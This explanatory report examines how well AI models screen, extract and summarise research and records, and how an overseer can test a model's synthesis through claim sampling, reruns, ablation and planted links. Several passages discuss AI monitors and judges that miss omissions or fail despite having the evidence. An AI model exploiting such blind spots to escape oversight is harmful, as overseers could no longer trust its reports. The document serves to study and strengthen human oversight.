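A systematic review is a good test of synthesis because it has distinct stages. Reviewers screen thousands of articles by title and abstract, read the remaining ones in full, extract data and then combine the results. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared the decisions of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, with those of experts who had reviewed research on dangerous pathogens. The scores are F1, which here combines the share of the model's selections that were right with the share of the right items that it selected.

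The best model scored 0.77 at screening abstracts and 0.87 at screening full texts. The models scored 0.72–0.80 at recognising whether an article contained a given kind of data, and 0.61–0.67 at recording the details. An article may give estimates for several ages, places and periods, and a figure is useless if the model attaches it to the wrong group.

Errors at an early stage matter most, because discarded articles never reach the later stages. When the model gpt-oss-120b screened both abstracts and full texts, it kept 81% of the relevant articles, and a reader of the finished review would have no sign that the other 19% were missing. It kept 92% when people had screened the abstracts, and 89% when it skipped the abstracts and read every full text.

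Six epidemiologists examined that model's output. They judged 77–83% of the details it recorded to be accurate and found the output a useful starting point. They also noticed that the model sometimes failed to distinguish an article's own findings from earlier work the article cited. A review built on such records could count the same evidence twice. The study didn't test the last stage, writing the review.

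In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, on 244 research papers, company reports, policy briefs and news articles about AI and work. Claude Sonnet 4 made the correct screening decision for 82.8% of the documents. The systems extracted titles and sources with over 90% agreement. Performance declined most when they interpreted documents and synthesised across them, and the researchers still considered expert judgement essential for both tasks. Two reviewers rated those stages, so the scores are more subjective than the screening results.

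The results were closer in a direct comparison with experts. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, asked ten specialists to each write a short summary of the research on one question. Three models, a version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions from article abstracts. The specialists then rated summaries on topics other than their own, without knowing who had written them.

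| Score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Claude Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only ten questions the study could easily have missed a real difference. The raters preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons and correctly identified it as human-written in 32, where guessing would give about 12 or 13. They were also unusually good judges of completeness, because headache specialists know which trials a summary should mention and an overseer who needs the summary usually doesn't.

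### How much an overseer can rely on the result

People who favour relying on these systems argue that the alternative to an imperfect reading is no reading at all if nobody has time to do the work. The pathogen reviews began with an average of 9,132 articles each, and the model took about 20 hours to do what would have taken people an estimated 385. People also miss a good deal. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rating summaries of simulated patient records found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's and 12 in those by other clinicians. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* reports a clearer advantage for AI, and in a test described by Targeted Oncology (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found about twice as many planted errors in discharge summaries as cancer specialists did. Most of the models in these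 studies are well behind today's best.

Sceptics reply that all these results depend on an answer key, because someone planted the errors, deleted the requirements or listed the relevant articles. When an overseer asks whether anything in a month of logs should worry her, there is no answer key, so nobody can say what share of the worrying entries the model found. Better benchmark scores don't remove this problem. GPT-6 Astra can pick out one of eight near-identical passages almost without error, but the best pass rate on the MLCR-AA medical records test, where a model has to decide for itself what matters, is still below 44%.

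Much of the disagreement is about what an overseer can conclude when the model reports no problem. Suppose one session in ten contains a decision she ought to know about. With GLM-5.3's detection and false alarm rates, a session without an alarm would still have an 8.6% chance of containing such a decision. With the graph, the chance would be 5.7%. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that nothing needs her attention. She can calculate these chances only because Sun and colleagues measured the rates on sessions with known answers, and she wouldn't have those rates for a new kind of problem.

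The argument for relying on a model's synthesis is strongest when the model raises a concern, because a person can then check it, and any real problem found in material that nobody would have read is a gain. The argument is much weaker when someone takes a summary that reports no problems to mean there are none, or when the summary replaces material a person would otherwise have read. A doctor who would have read the whole chart can be worse off with a summary, even a good one.

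### Which findings carry over to oversight

Whatever the model, when overseers haven't read the sources, checking a statement is different from noticing that something is missing, and a later stage can't recover what an earlier one discarded.

AgentMonBench is the most direct measurement because its monitors do what an overseer would ask of them. They often fail even when the evidence is already in their input, and this probably applies beyond software. Similarly, a model in Liu and Liu's study could state a company's risk but gave advice that didn't reflect it, and models in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's study identified the more reliable source but then didn't use its record. The size of the graph's benefit is less likely to carry over, because contracts and correspondence often lack the explicit links found in code and agent logs.

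The medical results make it likely that an accurate, well-written summary of an agent's work will sometimes leave out something important. But the percentages are specific to the tools tested, several of which are obsolete, and depend on what doctors consider important. The scores in systematic reviews are also specific to the models tested, which newer ones have since replaced. The headache comparison is the least informative about oversight because its raters already knew the literature.

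None of these studies tested the most important case, in which an overseer has to act on a model's synthesis without time to read the sources, and the model has missed a connection in them. Researchers could test this by planting connections in a set of documents and counting how often people make the wrong decision when given the synthesis, a sample of the sources, or both.

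## Checking a synthesis before relying on it

The reviewer deciding whether to act on the model's answer can test it without reading the whole file. The tests range from looking up a few statements to having someone reread part of the sources. The quickest ones mostly check what the synthesis contains, so she needs the others to find out what is missing.

### Looking up the claims

A reviewer can check a synthesis with the least work by having the model link every claim to a page, table row or picture, and then looking up a sample. Once a program has confirmed that the quotations appear in the sources, the reviewer only has to judge whether each passage supports its claim.

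Sampling catches common errors better than rare ones. If 5 of 100 claims are false, a random sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. A reader should therefore look up every claim on which the conclusion depends, such as a deadline, and sample only from the rest. Even correct citations for every claim would not reveal that the model had overlooked a relevant source, such as a photograph.

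### Changing the order and running again

A user can check a synthesis by running the model again with the documents in a different order, which costs about a dollar for a file of 110,000 tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price. If the answer changes, she shouldn't rely on it until she knows why. The answer may also change by chance, so she needs a few runs in the original order for comparison. Position sweeps, which test the same evidence at different places in the context, support this check only indirectly, because they show that order can change an answer but not how often a rerun exposes a bad synthesis.

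Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of runs. Five independent runs will then disagree 83% of the time, alerting the user to a problem. But if the answer depends on connecting a photograph with an email, and the model almost never does so and is wrong in 95% of runs, all five will agree on the wrong answer 77% of the time.

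### Removing a piece the answer needs

If an answer depends on a document, it should change when that document is gone. Suppose the reviewer suspects that the model ignored the email of 20 February. Deleting it from the original file would tell her little. The pumps came on open pallets, so the deadline is 1 March with or without the email. She therefore makes a test copy in which the email extends the deadline unconditionally, and runs each version five times:

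| Version of the file | Correct deadline | Model's answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 March | 1 March |
| Original without the email | 1 March | 1 March |
| Email extends the deadline unconditionally | 15 March | 1 March |
| The same copy without the email | 1 March | 1 March |

The answer should have changed by two weeks between the last two versions, but it stayed the same. The model's original answer was right only because the condition about crates happened not to be met. If the pumps had arrived in sealed crates, the model would probably have given the same answer, and the supplier would have faced a false accusation.

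She should still read the model's explanation, since it may have discounted the email because the sender might not have been able to change the contract. Five runs is also a small sample, and a model that used the email 45% of the time would still ignore it in all five runs in about one test out of twenty.

Liu and Liu's experiment with company filings is the best evidence for this kind of test, because changing a single paragraph revealed that a risk the model could state had no measurable effect on its advice. Like them, the reviewer should replace whatever she removes with neutral text of the same length, to keep the file's length constant.

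The test requires her to know which document to remove. If she doesn't, she could replace the 300 documents 15 at a time, which takes 20 runs, and then test each document in any group that changes the output. This could still miss evidence that appears in two documents. If the delivery note and the warehouse log both list sealed crates, removing either one may not change the output, even though the model relied on them.

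### Why absence is hard to check

It takes only one more prompt to ask a model what a synthesis left out, but models are much worse at finding omissions than at checking statements. With an omission, there is no statement to look up, so the checker has to work out what the synthesis should have contained, which is most of the original task.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested how well models spot wrongly included and missing items in answer keys, which are lists of everything that counts as correct. Models detected wrongly included items 6–7 times as often as missing ones. The gap narrows after accounting for false alarms on correct keys. Detection exceeded the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and by 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point excess could be due to chance.

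The same study suggests getting round the problem by asking the model to judge one candidate at a time. Models were far better at this than at listing all the right candidates, even when every candidate was in the prompt. On simple rules such as "contains a double letter", Qwen2.5 models answering without reasoning first had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged words one at a time, and between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed the matching words. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's gap on this kind of task almost disappeared, but that may not hold for a synthesis of the supplier file, because no simple rule determines what belongs in it.

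### AbsenceBench, and a newer score

The best-known early test of this weakness, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025), gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to software code, and the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The two highest average F1 scores were 71.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with reasoning on.

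GPT-4.1 mini scored only 30.2 at finding lines deleted from poems, but it found nearly all the lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers inserted in a separate test. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention causes this difference, because it works by matching keys and a gap has no key. Putting a visible marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. That fits their explanation, but a marker would also help any reader by showing where to look.

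*Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a standard format for describing evaluations, includes a rerun with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code, an average of 81.1. The code score was low because of false alarms. The model found 99.9% of the missing lines in code but listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than 4 were missing.

Much of the improvement came from how the test was run. The score over all missing lines together rose from 71.3 in a first run to 96.1 after the researchers ran the test in batches of 80 items, checked that no item was missing or out of order, and repeated the batches that had gone wrong. A 2025 model can thus nearly solve the easy parts of this test when someone organises the work for it. But an ordinary file-comparison program could solve all of it, because the complete original is available to compare line by line.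 That method would not work for checking a synthesis, which differs from its sources in almost every sentence.

### Omission blindness in AI judges

In August, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied AI-written notes of medical consultations and "judges", second models that read the transcript and the note and flag problems. The researchers have some commercial interest in the subject because they use such a judge in their own evaluation product.

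They first listed the facts that each transcript established and used the list to repair a reference note until it was complete. They then made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. Eight basic judges covered every combination of three choices: whether to check for completeness as well as unsupported statements, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether to judge once or eight times.

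When judges rated both notes in a pair, they rated the flawed one lower in 79–94% of pairs where a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% where one had been omitted. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge has no complete copy to compare with and must decide whether to flag a note on its own. The judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

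Five kinds of remedy failed to produce what Fox and colleagues call usable detection, meaning that a judge flags notes with omissions clearly more often than complete ones and flags at most 10% of the complete ones. Where the table gives ranges, they cover four judges before the change and four after it:

| Remedy | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Complete notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as support | 1.0–9.6 → 4.7–42.3 | 1.5–8.9 → 5.7–32.1 |
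| Give a score instead of yes or no | 9.6–42.3 → 1.0–8.3 | 7.4–32.1 → 1.5–6.5 |
| Judge eight times instead of once | 1.0–40.3 → 2.4–42.3 | 1.5–31.8 → 2.1–32.1 |
| Add an explicit instruction to report omissions | 13.1 → 25.6 | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Let a program rewrite the prompt | 13.0 → 8.4 | 6.4 → 6.4 |

Most of these changes made the judge flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both, but the explicit instruction nearly doubled detection without raising the false-alarm rate. It fails only because that rate, 12.1%, is above the researchers' limit. A reviewer who can tolerate one false alarm in eight might reasonably use it.

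The result also depends on the settings. All these judges came from one GPT family and were set to give short answers with reasoning off. A Gemini judge with one of the same basic prompts flagged 19–21% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. So "blindness" is too strong for models in general, although the Gemini judge still missed most omissions and was much better at catching added or altered facts.

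### Turning absence into a list of questions

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. Fox and colleagues built two versions of this procedure.

One form is a series of separate calls. A model extracts the facts without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and the judge checks whether the note contains each fact. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This form caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, at $0.45 a note. Each flag names the missing fact. The other form is a single long prompt with reasoning on. It caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, for under 5 cents a note, but it returns only a score. The prompt-rewriting program had found this prompt in an earlier search, but the prompt performed badly then because the judge had no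 room to carry out the steps.

The separate verdicts matter more than the list. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement on the paired notes.

If one note in ten omits something important, then at the single prompt's rates a flagged note has a 40% chance of an omission and an unflagged note still has a 7% chance, so the lack of a flag is again little reassurance.

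For the supplier file, the reviewer would start a new conversation without the synthesis and ask for every date, condition, exception and relevant picture, each with its source. She would then ask whether the synthesis accounts for each item. The list should include the open pallets, and the check should show that the synthesis omits them. A synthesis could still mention both the pallets and the email without connecting them, so she should turn every condition into a separate question, such as "does the synthesis establish whether the crates were sealed?"

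### Whether people do better

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted problems. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Fox and colleagues report from the same study that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

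People may therefore not share AI judges' particular difficulty catching omissions, though they miss many omissions and errors. The comparison is loose because the physicians were editing short replies as part of simulated daily work, while the judges' only task was to compare notes with full transcripts. The physicians' result also rests on four drafts, too few to show that people catch omissions in general as easily as errors. A judge that catches 36.9% of omissions isn't necessarily better than a physician who catches a third, because the omissions were different.

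### OmitEHR, a partial answer

A list of facts can be so long that nobody wants to check all of it, so a checker also needs to know which ones matter. Lin and colleagues' method, OmitEHR, learns this from summaries that doctors wrote before AI tools were common:

1. For 5,000 hospital stays, a model labelled which of 2.9 million sentences in the notes had made it into the doctor's summary.
2. A much smaller model learned from 3,500 of those stays to predict which sentences a doctor would include.
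3. For a new AI summary, the small model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100.
4. The program presents the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

Screening a summary took 18–20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents. Learning what matters from past summaries worked considerably better than asking a language model. Two clinicians reviewed 250 sentences flagged by the first method across 25 stays. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of them as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. When a language model judged importance instead, the figures were 33% and 7%.

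These figures measure how often a flag is right, but not what share of all omissions the method finds. In a separate test on 750 stays, the top 100 sentences included on average only 52% of those labelled as belonging in the summary, so the method never checks much of the relevant material. The clinicians also saw no sentences that the summary already covered, so the test couldn't show how readily they confirm whatever they are shown.

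OmitEHR needs thousands of earlier summaries of the same kind, which hospitals have but the reviewer probably doesn't. A method that learns what people usually include may also rank an unusual but decisive detail too low, and a photograph of open pallets could be such a detail.

### Planting links with known answers

Planting facts takes more preparation, but it lets the reviewer measure how often the model misses a connection. The reviewer writes pairs of facts that lead to a conclusion only when combined, and hides them in copies of the file. In one email, the supplier might offer to replace faulty seals for free if the buyer reports them within ten days, while a service log shows that the buyer reported them after fourteen. A good synthesis should include the conclusion that the free replacement no longer applies.

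She plants 30 such links, and the model finds all 30. If its true miss rate is *p* and the links are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A perfect score on 30 links still allows a miss rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would find four out of four real links only about two-thirds of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 links without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. If the model missed one of the 30, the limit would rise to about 15%.

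The calculation assumes that real links are as easy to find as planted ones, which results from Fox and colleagues give reason to doubt. They set a threshold for their single prompt on constructed notes, then applied it to real ones. The prompt flagged 85% of real notes with a verified omission, but its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 44%. Both rates changed because real notes lack many things at once, while each constructed note lacks only one.

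The invented facts she plants should therefore resemble the file's own contents, with some linking a photograph to a sentence and others linking a table to an exception. She should spread these links over several copies of the file, since 30 links in one copy may succeed or fail together. The synthesis she acts on must come from the original file, without any invented facts.

### A second reader for part of the sources

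The most expensive check is to have someone else read some of the documents. Using a second model costs less, but it may share the first one's weaknesses. Fox and colleagues' two methods used the same judge model, and together they caught an omission in 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone. A model from another developer might catch more.

A person who reads a random fifth of 300 documents has only a 4% chance of seeing both halves of a link between two of them. If the synthesis already contains one half, the chance of seeing the other is 20%. For example, someone who knows from the synthesis that the extension depended on sealed crates needs to find only the photograph. The reader should therefore know the conditions in the synthesis before starting on the documents.

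Choosing what to check helps more than sampling at random. The reader can start with the kinds of material that models handle worst and with documents that the synthesis never cites. If the supplier file holds forty photographs, she can look at all of them in a few minutes and find the one that shows the pumps on open pallets.
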